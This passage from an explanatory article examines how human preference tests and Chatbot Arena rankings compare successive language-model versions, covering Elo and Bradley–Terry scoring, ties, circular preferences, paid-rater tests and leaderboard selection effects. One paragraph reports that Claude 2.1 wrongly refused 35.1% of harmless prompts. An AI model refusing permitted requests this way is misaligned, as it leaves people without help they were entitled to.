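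P(new beats old) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(new) − s(old))).

Only the difference between scores matters. The fitting software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With only two models and no ties, the fitted scores simply reproduce the preference rate.

Arena presents these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a lead of D points,

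P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), and so D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

GPT-4's 70.2% preference rate corresponds to odds of 0.702 / 0.298 = 2.36, or a lead of 400 × log₁₀(2.36) = 149 points. The 95% interval from sampling error runs from about 139 to 159 points. A lead in points can also be converted to a preference rate. Arena once measured a 49-point gap between two GPT-4 snapshots, which corresponds to an expected preference rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−49/400)), or 57%, for the higher-ranked one. Even when a gap clearly separates two models on a leaderboard, people may still choose the lower-ranked one more than 40% of the time.

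In chess, players' Elo ratings change after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K = 10, a version that expects to win 70.2% of the time gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 7 for a loss. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for people who improve with practice. A fixed snapshot doesn't improve, though, so in late 2023 *Chatbot Arena* replaced this method with a Bradley–Terry fit in which the order of votes makes no difference. The displayed scores kept the Elo scale.

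The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Counting each one as half a win and half a loss fits them in, but pulls the two scores together. An extension that Davidson proposed in 1970, which Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe in detail, adds a parameter ν for how readily raters declare a tie:

- P(new wins) = π(new) / Z
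- P(old wins) = π(old) / Z
- P(tie) = ν√(π(new) × π(old)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. The 45 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses fit exactly if π(new) = 2.25, π(old) = 1 and ν = 1.17. The newer version's lead is then 400 × log₁₀(2.25), or 141 points, the same as when the developer leaves ties out. Under the half-win rule, the same votes give a lead of only 89 points.

Davidson's formula assumes that ties become rarer as the gap between two models grows, but Tang and colleagues mostly did not find this pattern. Ameli and colleagues also found that a single value of ν fitted Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%. They reduced the errors about a hundredfold by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* uses Davidson's extension with a separate value of ν for each of its questions, and adjusts each model's score for the rater's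 age, ethnicity and politics.

### Chains of versions and circular preferences

Developers usually compare a new version with the one before it. A reader can estimate how the newest version would do against a much older one by multiplying the odds from each comparison. If version 2 beats version 1 in 60% of comparisons, and version 3 beats version 2 in 60%, the odds of each win are 60/40, or 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, version 3 should then beat version 1 with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69% of the time.

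This calculation assumes that preferences run in a consistent order, and groups of people can break that assumption even if each individual is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three equally large groups of raters rank three versions as follows:

| Group | Favorite | Second choice | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| B | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
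| C | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

Groups A and B prefer version 2 to version 1, so version 2 wins by two to one. Groups A and C prefer version 3 to version 2, so version 3 wins by the same margin. The developer can truthfully announce that each new version was preferred to the previous one in 67% of comparisons. But groups B and C prefer version 1 to version 3, so the oldest version beats the newest by two to one. Multiplying the odds from the first two comparisons would have wrongly predicted that version 3 beats version 1 in 80% of comparisons.

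The problem is much older than language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces it to Ramon Llull and to Condorcet, after whom the voting paradox is named. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a simulation assigned random shares of raters to the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the mixtures produced a circle. Real groups overlap much more than random ones, so this figure does not estimate how often circles occur with real model versions. Different groups still rank models differently. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Mistral's Magistral Medium was the favorite of Americans aged 18 to 34 and came fifth among those aged 55 and over.

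Xing found circular patterns in Arena votes that were larger than sampling noise would explain, and suggested uneven attention as a possible cause. Raters may easily notice the difference between one pair of models but overlook an equally important difference between another pair.

Uneven attention can also rank the worse version first. In an example of Xing's, model A is better than model B, and B is better than model C. With 100 votes on each pair, A might beat both B and C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 88 to 12. Raters prefer the better model in every pair. But when every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by total wins, so B ranks above A, with 128 wins to 120. If A were the new version and B the old one, the leaderboard would show a decline even though people preferred the new version in direct comparisons.

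The fitting software will produce a ranking from any set of votes. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, propose a test of whether that ranking reflects a real order. The test keeps the size of each result, randomly reverses the directions many times, and checks how often a single set of scores fits the scrambled results at least as well as the real ones. In one example, the results among five items were mostly circular, but a fit still put one item first. The scores explained only 6% of the variation in the results, and 90% of the scrambled versions fit at least as well. On Arena votes, the test agreed with the Bradley–Terry results for a group of LLaMA models but not for a group of Pythia models. Luo and Liu caution that an order may still exist when the test finds no significant one.

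A developer that tests each release only against the previous one cannot detect a circle of preferences, in which people prefer version B to A and C to B, but also A to C. Detecting it would require comparing A with C directly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) makes the same point about games in which most pairs of players never meet. The developer can solve this by also including an older version in the test.

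### How few votes can change a ranking

When two models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can decide which ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models. Both were snapshots of GPT-4 Turbo, and the older one, gpt-4-1106-preview, moved ahead of the newer gpt-4-0125-preview.

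In both votes, the older snapshot had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Neither vote compared the two snapshots with each other. An unexpected result changes Bradley–Terry scores more than an expected one. If a model is expected to beat its opponent 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it. One unexpected vote involving an unrelated model can therefore affect the order of two versions more than many expected votes.

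Arena also publishes ranks that allow for uncertainty, in which a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. These ranks were more robust, but Huang and colleagues could still change which models shared first place by removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total. Rankings from expert judgments on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, were much more robust, and changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

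These are worst cases, since the researchers chose the most damaging votes to remove. When they removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The result is a good reason to ignore a narrow leaderboard lead between two snapshots, but it has little bearing on a large gap in a direct test. If GPT-4's labelers recorded no ties, someone would have to remove more than 2,100 of GPT-4's wins, about 40% of all the votes, before GPT-3.5 came out ahead.

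## Laboratory tests with paid raters

OpenAI's 2022 test of InstructGPT set the pattern for tests in which developers pay people to compare answers from two versions of a model, and it is still one of the best documented.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which had the same architecture but was trained further on human feedback. InstructGPT came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The answers were judged by about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI who had passed a screening test.

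Paid labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model in 85% of comparisons (±3 percentage points). The rate fell to 71% (±4 points) when the team began each GPT-3 prompt with a passage showing the model how to follow instructions. To find this passage, two researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, and the team kept the version whose answers the reward model scored highest.

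On the Elo scale, the newer version's lead fell from about 301 points to about 156. Two people working for an hour closed nearly half the gap. A preference rate therefore depends partly on how much effort the developer puts into prompting the older model, and few developers describe that effort.

Training mattered more than size, as labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to answers from the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The paper's main chart compares the two indirectly, by showing how often each one beat a third model, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example answers. This assumes that people rank the models in a consistent order.

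Many of the labelers had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their personal tastes. But a separate group who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These labelers came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test.

The team also divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of those choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training. The small difference suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. Neither check shows what the general public would have chosen, since all the labelers were contractors from the same few sources.

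The labelers' separate yes-or-no ratings give some reason to think that they preferred InstructGPT because it followed instructions better. It kept to explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

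### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

In the GPT-4 test a year later, labelers preferred the newer model on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. OpenAI described this test in far less detail and did not report how many labelers took part, whether more than one judged each prompt, or whether any had also helped train the model.

OpenAI also identified the other model in the preference comparison only as "GPT-3.5". In factual accuracy tests in the same report, it compared GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT, all based on GPT-3.5. If labelers saw answers from one of the older versions, GPT-4 was probably compared with a weaker model than the one ChatGPT users had at the time.

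The lack of a breakdown by task matters more, because GPT-4's improvement on exams was very uneven. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. But both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, and 2 out of 5 on each of two high school exams in English language and literature. Exam essays are a poor guide to how people will judge everyday writing, such as a plumbing notice, but these results make it plausible that GPT-4's lead was much larger on some requests than on others. A rate of 70.2% could reflect a modest lead on everything, or a very large lead on technical questions and hardly any on writing.

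### Google's separate score for instruction following

In *Gemini* (2023), Google compared Gemini Pro with its predecessor, PaLM 2, using raters who did not know which model had written which answer. The raters preferred Gemini Pro 59.2% of the time for following instructions, 65.0% for creative writing and 68.5% for safety.

Google also gave 95% confidence intervals, which allow a reader to estimate the size of the test. The interval for following instructions runs from 57.6% to 60.8%, so the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives

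n = p(1 − p) / SE² = 0.592 × 0.408 / 0.0082² ≈ 3,600 comparisons.

The same calculation gives about 2,000 comparisons for creative writing and 1,400 for safety. These estimates assume that the judgments were independent and that there were no ties.

Instruction following showed the smallest of the three improvements, at 59.2%. If Google had published only an overall rate, it would have been higher with almost any mix of the three, and a reader might have attributed all of it to better instruction following.

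In a separate test, Google had raters mark whether each response followed each instruction in its prompt. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, a version of PaLM 2 followed 59.5% of the individual instructions and Gemini with the Pro model followed 77.8%. The share of responses that followed every instruction rose from 25.5% to 38.5%, so the newer model still broke at least one instruction on most of these prompts. A preference rate would not have shown this. This test and the preference comparison may have used different prompts and slightly different versions of the models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

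For some other comparisons, *Gemini* used a score that also reflects how strongly raters preferred an answer. Google converted each verdict to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, with positive numbers for the newer model, and averaged them. Gemini with Pro scored 0.19 on coding against the September 2023 version of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Gemini Advanced, which used the larger Ultra model, then scored 0.13 against Gemini with Pro. These scores cannot be converted to preference rates, because many slight preferences and a few strong ones can produce the same average.

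### The Claude model cards

Anthropic's measures of human preference have changed between releases. The launch post *Claude 2* emphasized benchmark gains, such as a rise from 56.0% to 71.2% on a Python programming test. Anthropic switched to win rates in its March 2024 report, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, and noted there that an earlier technical report had used Elo scores for human feedback.

For that report, raters held conversations with the models on assigned types of tasks. At each turn, they saw two responses and had to choose the better one, using criteria written for the task. Raters in this design know what they meant by a request, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted. But the raters were paid to make up their requests and may not have cared much about the answers.

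Anthropic compared Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 2 models and with Claude Instant, an older, cheaper model. Experts in subjects such as finance and medicine preferred Claude 3 Sonnet 60–80% of the time. Anthropic estimated the improvement over Claude 2 models at roughly 50 to 200 Elo points, depending on the subject. Those gains correspond to preference rates of about 57% to 76%. Anthropic acknowledged that human feedback is noisy and that crowdworkers' conversations do not fully represent real use.

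Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gave preference rates against Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's most capable model, for 13 kinds of task. The table shows how often raters preferred each model to Opus on seven of the tasks.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 82% | 47% | 37% | 33% |
| Honesty | 66% | 38% | 36% | 42% |
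| Creative writing | 62% | 46% | 40% | 34% |
| Coding | 60% | 45% | 41% | 33% |
| Instruction following | 56% | 38% | 31% | 28% |
| Languages other than English | 55% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| Harmlessness | 52% | 47% | 50% | 55% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus on every task, but its lead on instruction following was smaller than on 10 of the other 12 tasks. Its win rate on instruction following was 56%, equivalent to a lead of about 42 Elo points, compared with 82% in law, or about 263 points.

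Anthropic did not report the number of comparisons or any confidence intervals. For the confidence interval to exclude an even split, the 56% result would need about 260 independent comparisons, which Anthropic may well have had, and the 52% result for harmlessness would need about 2,400.

Claude 2.1, the oldest model in the table, did best on harmlessness, where raters preferred it to Opus 55% of the time. Raters tried to provoke toxic or harmful responses and chose the less harmful one. Claude 2.1's caution probably helped, because a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to write something harmful. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, while Opus refused about 9%. Such refusals make a model less useful to someone with an ordinary request. Claude 2.1 also had a higher rate on honesty than the two smaller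 Claude 3 models, although Anthropic reported only how each model compared with Opus.

### o1-preview and GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o

In OpenAI's next major test, people preferred the newer model for some tasks but not others. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. For OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), "human trainers" compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts in many subjects. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and math, but OpenAI acknowledged that they did not prefer it for some language tasks. Raters preferred GPT-4o on prompts that asked for personal writing, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

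The newer model was far better at reasoning, scoring 44.6% on a difficult high school math competition with a single attempt at each problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. That improvement evidently did little to improve its personal letters. A single overall preference rate would have hidden this difference between subjects.

The term "human trainers" suggests that some of the judges may also have produced training data. OpenAI did not report a check with separate raters like the one it ran for InstructGPT. It also did not say whether raters knew how long each model took to answer, and raters who see only the finished text can't penalize a model for being slow.

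OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, emphasizing conversation and understanding what people mean. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reported preference rates over GPT-4o of 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2%. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, a short profile of the model, matches these to creative, everyday and professional requests respectively. The rates correspond to leads of about 48, 49 and 94 Elo points, compared with 149 for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Creative requests had the lowest rate, even though OpenAI recommended the model for writing and design. OpenAI did not publish the number of testers or prompts, or explain how it treated ties.

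None of the three rates measures instruction following separately. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user writes that they are having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 answers in a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether they want to talk about it or would like a distraction. OpenAI shows this beside a longer answer with six numbered pieces of advice. The user gives no instruction or constraint, so a preference for the shorter answer can only reflect a guess about what the user needs or a liking for the answer's tone.

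### Whether developers still publish these figures

Since 2025, some prominent release documents have compared new models with their predecessors mainly on task benchmarks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for example, uses benchmark scores to compare Google's new models with Gemini 1.5. Readers also have to check what a developer means by "win rate", because the Gemini 1.5 report used the term for benchmark results, as the commentary *The Gemini 1.5 Report* points out.

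OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies heavily on automated comparisons with earlier models. In one, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, and software labeled the replies for prohibited content. Sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while prohibited responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. A system card is mainly about safety, so it is not the first place to look for a preference rate.

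Developers still run preference tests, however. In November 2025, xAI reported how often people preferred Grok 4.1 to its previous model, although the choices came from live users rather than paid raters. A few documents cannot establish how common such figures now are across the industry, but they show that developers can now put out a major release without one.

Benchmarks are easier to repeat than preference tests, but they can miss much of what people use a model for. Ouyang and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training two versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, which are large collections of public language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. One reason was that such collections are weighted toward tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly asked for writing and ideas. Anthropic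 used human raters for a similar reason, arguing in its Claude 3 report that they notice differences that matter to users but do not show up in benchmarks.

Benchmarks also leave the developer with choices that can change which version comes out ahead. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against written criteria, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. OpenAI then adjusted the scores for length, which put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead, 57.0 to 56.5. The adjustment is reasonable, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion and GPT-5.5's answers were about 30% longer.

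In 2026, Microsoft tested its model MAI-Thinking-1 with Surge, a company that supplies raters. Generalists and professional experts compared answers blind on 1,276 tasks, which included single requests and longer conversations. The tests covered whether a model understood the task, followed instructions, gave the right amount of detail, wrote clearly and helped the user toward their goal.

With 1,276 independent tasks, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The longer conversations should also reveal problems that a single answer can't, such as forgetting an earlier constraint. But Microsoft's model was compared with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the result does not show whether it had improved on an earlier Microsoft model. The description of the protocol comes from Surge, which sells such tests and has an interest in presenting them well.

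### What the developer controls

The main advantage of a laboratory test is that both versions answer the same prompts and the raters don't know which is which. If raters clearly prefer one version, the cause must be something in the answers. A developer that compares user satisfaction before and after a release can't be as sure of the cause, because the users and their requests may also have changed.

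The developer still chooses the tasks used to compare the versions. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for o1-preview, which probably showed a reasoning model's strengths better than a random sample of ChatGPT requests would have. Anthropic selected the kinds of task its raters worked on. Neither choice is unfair in itself, but both matter to readers who want to know how the versions would compare on their own requests.

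The choice of opponent can have an even larger effect. Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus and reported 56% for instruction following. Claude 3 Sonnet, the previous model with the same name, won only 38% of its comparisons with Opus. Multiplying the odds gives

(56 / 44) × (62 / 38) = 2.08,

or an expected preference rate of about 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Claude 3 Sonnet. The same calculation gives about 77% over Claude 2.1. Anthropic chose the hardest opponent of the three, and a less demanding choice would have given it a more impressive figure for the same model.

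For the same reason, the decline from 85% for InstructGPT to 70.2% for GPT-4 and 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not show that progress was slowing. InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was compared with Opus, a recent model with a great deal of it.

Finally, the developer decides which results to publish. Suppose a developer compares two equally good versions on 13 independent kinds of task, and each comparison has a 2.5% chance of putting the newer version significantly ahead through random variation. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹³, or about 28%, and a developer that published only that result would seem to have found a real improvement. Publishing the results for every kind of task makes this false impression much less likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead on all 13 of Anthropic's tasks. If the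 two models were equally good and each task was an independent coin toss, that would happen only about once in 8,000 tries.

Developers sometimes publish results that don't favor the new model. OpenAI reported that raters did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks, and Anthropic's chart showed the older model, Claude 2.1, ahead on harmlessness. In other cases, developers publish no comparison. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* covers honesty and the use of long documents, where the new version gave 30% fewer incorrect answers, but includes no human preference comparison with Claude 2. Anthropic said it published only an appendix because Claude 2.1 was not a new base model. It may never have run such a comparison, but outsiders can't rule out that it did and the result was disappointing.

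A developer could remove this doubt by announcing the prompts, the comparison model and the categories before collecting any votes. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4 when it registered predictions of the model's score on a set of programming problems before training finished. The predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems, and OpenAI reported that as well.

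## Public blind votes on Arena

Anyone can vote on Arena. Suppose the landlord submits the request for a water notice there. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The landlord can vote at once, or keep chatting with both models until one is clearly better. *Chatbot Arena* describes four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one labeled "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

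Some voters try to find out which models they are talking to, for instance by asking for the models' names. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has used a language model to flag such conversations since July 2025 and excludes them from the scores. They account for less than 4% of votes. Arena also caps how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also discarded votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary.

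Arena voters may seldom compare two versions of the same model directly. In November 2026, Arena's main text board ranked 427 models on about 9.2 million votes. Spread evenly across the 90,951 possible pairs, that would be only about 100 votes per pair. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, and many old models were taken off the site before their successors were added. Comparing versions on Arena therefore usually means comparing their Bradley–Terry scores, which depend mostly on how each version did against other models.

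Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It began counting these votes in May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following. Arena counts only votes for one answer or the other, not ties. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, and it now adjusts the scores for both biases.

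### The two GPT-4 snapshots

The best-known case of voters preferring an older version involves GPT-4. On June 27, 2023, OpenAI's API switched automatically from the March snapshot, gpt-4-0314, to the June snapshot, gpt-4-0613. The March snapshot then disappeared from Arena. LMSYS, the research organization that then ran the site, had been counting votes for both snapshots as votes for "GPT-4". When it separated them that December, the March snapshot scored 1201 and the June snapshot 1152.

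In *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS offered three possible explanations:

- The people voting, or the prompts they wrote, had changed after June.
- The March snapshot had never faced the models that joined after June, so the comparison may have been unfair.
- People really did prefer the March snapshot.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that voters picked the stronger of two models more often in Arena's earliest months than afterward. Among votes that favored one answer, the stronger model's share fell by 9.4 percentage points between May 2023 and its low point later that year. A strong model that collected all its votes in spring 2023 could therefore have ended up with an inflated score.

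LMSYS put the March snapshot back on the site, where it would face the same voters and opponents as the June snapshot, and the June snapshot itself. After 1,000 new votes, its win rates against other models had held up. That alone is weak evidence, because 1,000 votes spread over many opponents leave few for each. But the March snapshot stayed on Arena until June 2024 and had appeared in nearly 60,000 comparisons by then. It still ranked higher on the November 2026 leaderboard, at 307th against 318th for the June snapshot. The ranks don't show whether the gap is still 49 points, but changes in the voters and a lack of new opponents can no longer easily explain why the March snapshot ranks higher.

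The votes can't show what people preferred about the version they chose. Researchers who tested the two versions directly found that they behaved differently on several tasks, but voters may have chosen answers for reasons unrelated to those tasks. OpenAI or Arena may simply have changed how the snapshots ran, though Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in answer length, which stayed almost constant for both snapshots over more than a year.

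OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo did not show a similar drop between its March and June snapshots. They scored 1106 and 1112, a difference too small to show which was better. The November snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, did worse than the June one after more than 5,000 votes. LMSYS called this drop strange and did not explain it.

Successive versions of Anthropic's early models are harder to compare. LMSYS's December 2023 update listed Claude 2.1 at 1118, only 10 points above Claude Instant 1, a cheaper model that had been on the site since the spring. That lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%. The update had no scores for Claude 1 or Claude 2, so it doesn't show whether each release improved on the last, and none of these three releases is on the November 2026 board. Claude 1 would also be a doubtful baseline because Arena served it under the undated name claude-1, which Chen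 and colleagues treat as an alias that may have pointed to more than one model. A fair comparison would use the public vote log and start with Claude 2, which appears in about 13,000 comparisons there, and Claude 2.1, which appears in about 39,000.

### The rankings in November 2026

On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, most developers' newer models rank above their older ones. Among OpenAI's models, the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 346th, the first GPT-4 is 307th, the first GPT-4o is 236th and GPT-4.1 is 152nd. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95th, Gemini 3 Pro is 24th and Gemini 4 Carbon is first.

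OpenAI's 2025 releases are the main exception. The table lists them by overall rank and also shows their rank on software and IT requests. "High" refers to how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Date of snapshot or arrival on Arena | Overall rank | Software rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 High | November 2025 | 79 | 101 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | 96 | 135 |
| ChatGPT-4o | March 2025 | 101 | 128 |
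| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 106 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 High | December 2025 | 108 | 114 |
| GPT-5 High | August 2025 | 113 | 144 |
| GPT-5 Chat | August 2025 | 126 | 147 |

GPT-4.5 and a version of GPT-4o are both above every model here called GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 High is also well above its successor, GPT-5.2 High.

Models at different ranks can be effectively tied. The board shows no scores for these seven models, but their ranks allow a rough estimate of the gaps. The 15th model scored 1493, and Granite 4.1 8B, at about rank 294, scored 1305, a difference of 188 points over 279 places, or about two-thirds of a point per place. If the spacing is roughly even, GPT-4.5 leads GPT-5.2 High by about 8 points and GPT-5 Chat by about 20, and GPT-5.1 High leads GPT-5.2 High by about 20.

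CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's scores from March 2026, shows an interval of ±4 points for a model with 42,000 votes and ±9 for one with 5,000. The margin of error on the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared intervals:

- √(4² + 4²) ≈ 6 points if both have about 42,000 votes
- √(9² + 9²) ≈ 13 points if both have about 5,000.

The 20-point gaps are larger than either margin, so people probably prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 Chat, and GPT-5.1 High to GPT-5.2 High. Both preferences are slight, since a 20-point gap means an expected win rate of about 53%. GPT-4.5 leads GPT-5.2 High by about 8 points, so the two could easily be tied, and ChatGPT-4o's lead over GPT-5.2 High is even smaller.

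Rankings also change with the type of request. On Arena's (2026) software and IT board, based on about 3.1 million of the votes, GPT-5.2 High moves ahead of both GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT-4o. GPT-5 High remains behind them, and GPT-5.1 High remains ahead of GPT-5.2 High. OpenAI's latest models also rank higher for software, with GPT-6.1 Sol 11th and GPT-6 Astra 15th, while no OpenAI model is in the overall top 15. Neither board isolates instruction following, so a high rank on either could come from accuracy, tone or layout instead.

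The name "GPT-5.2" also covers models with very different results. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), the Japanese bank's copy of the board for April 8, ranks a chat version of GPT-5.2 8th, just behind GPT-5.4 High in 6th and ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 in 16th. In CodeSOTA's copy from the previous month, GPT-5.4 High and the GPT-5.2 chat version were tied within the margin of error, with 1485 (±9) and 1482 (±6) points. Looking up only GPT-5.2 High would suggest that the release had gone badly with voters, but the chat version did well.

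Several older models near the top of the November board lead their successors by too little to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by two points, both with the High setting and without it. Claude Fable 5 also leads Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by two points. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. Anthropic's models from February to November 2026 are so close together that Arena voters can barely tell them apart in everyday chat.

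Arena has often displayed such results as ties. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* put models with 1451 and 1446 points joint first on an October 2025 board. When a model has few votes, the range of ranks it could hold is wide. In December 2025, one of the boards in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had only 51,497 votes. Its top model had 377 votes and an interval of ±33, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd.

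### Choosing the best of many candidates

These comparisons assume that each version went through the same process, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some didn't. They examined about two million Arena votes and 243 models, and found that Arena let certain companies test many unreleased models under hidden names and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena between January and March 2025.

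This inflates scores even if all the candidates are equally good. Each candidate's score is its true strength plus some random error, and a company that picks the highest score tends to pick the luckiest error:

E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[scoreᵢ].

Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, on Arena twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Both intervals were about ±20, so the 17-point gap was well within sampling error. They also entered two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

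How much a company gains this way depends on the number of votes. The best of 27 equally good candidates should come out about two standard errors above its true score. With intervals of ±21, that is a gain of about 21 points, equal to a 53% win rate against an identical model. With intervals of ±4, it is only about 4 points. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 candidates in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. The simulated candidates also differed in real strength, so a company that picks the best of them is partly choosing a model people do like more, which is a legitimate use of testing. The part of the gain due to luck should fade as the released model collects new votes.

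If a company tested one candidate for its old model and 27 for the new one, part of the measured improvement between versions would come from the extra attempts.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena shares its votes and prompts. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test how much the data helped, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard Arena prompts, with GPT-4o rather than people judging the answers. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the one with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%.

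Arena data helps partly because prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Singh and colleagues concluded that companies could be fitting their models to Arena rather than making them better in general, and noted that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly with more Arena data. But a multiple-choice test is a poor check on this, because training on chatbot prompts could well improve a model's answers to people elsewhere without raising its exam scores. The experiment shows that Arena data improves results on Arena's own prompts, but not how much of the gain carries over to other users.

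Their third objection applies directly to old versions. By their count, Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of requests also changed, with English prompts falling from over 80% of the total in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, and Russian prompts rising from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A retired model keeps the score it earned on an earlier mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, as the second task became more common, changed the final ranking. LMSYS had the same worry about GPT-4's March snapshot and could only settle it by bringing the model back.

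Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They therefore had a stake in the outcome, but their experiment with two identical models is easy for others to repeat.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to models that appear very often, which also widened its intervals. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. This addresses part of the criticism, because new votes remove most of the advantage of a lucky test. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena permanently publish every private result and set a public limit on the number of candidates, such as three at a time,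 but the changelog records neither of these changes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

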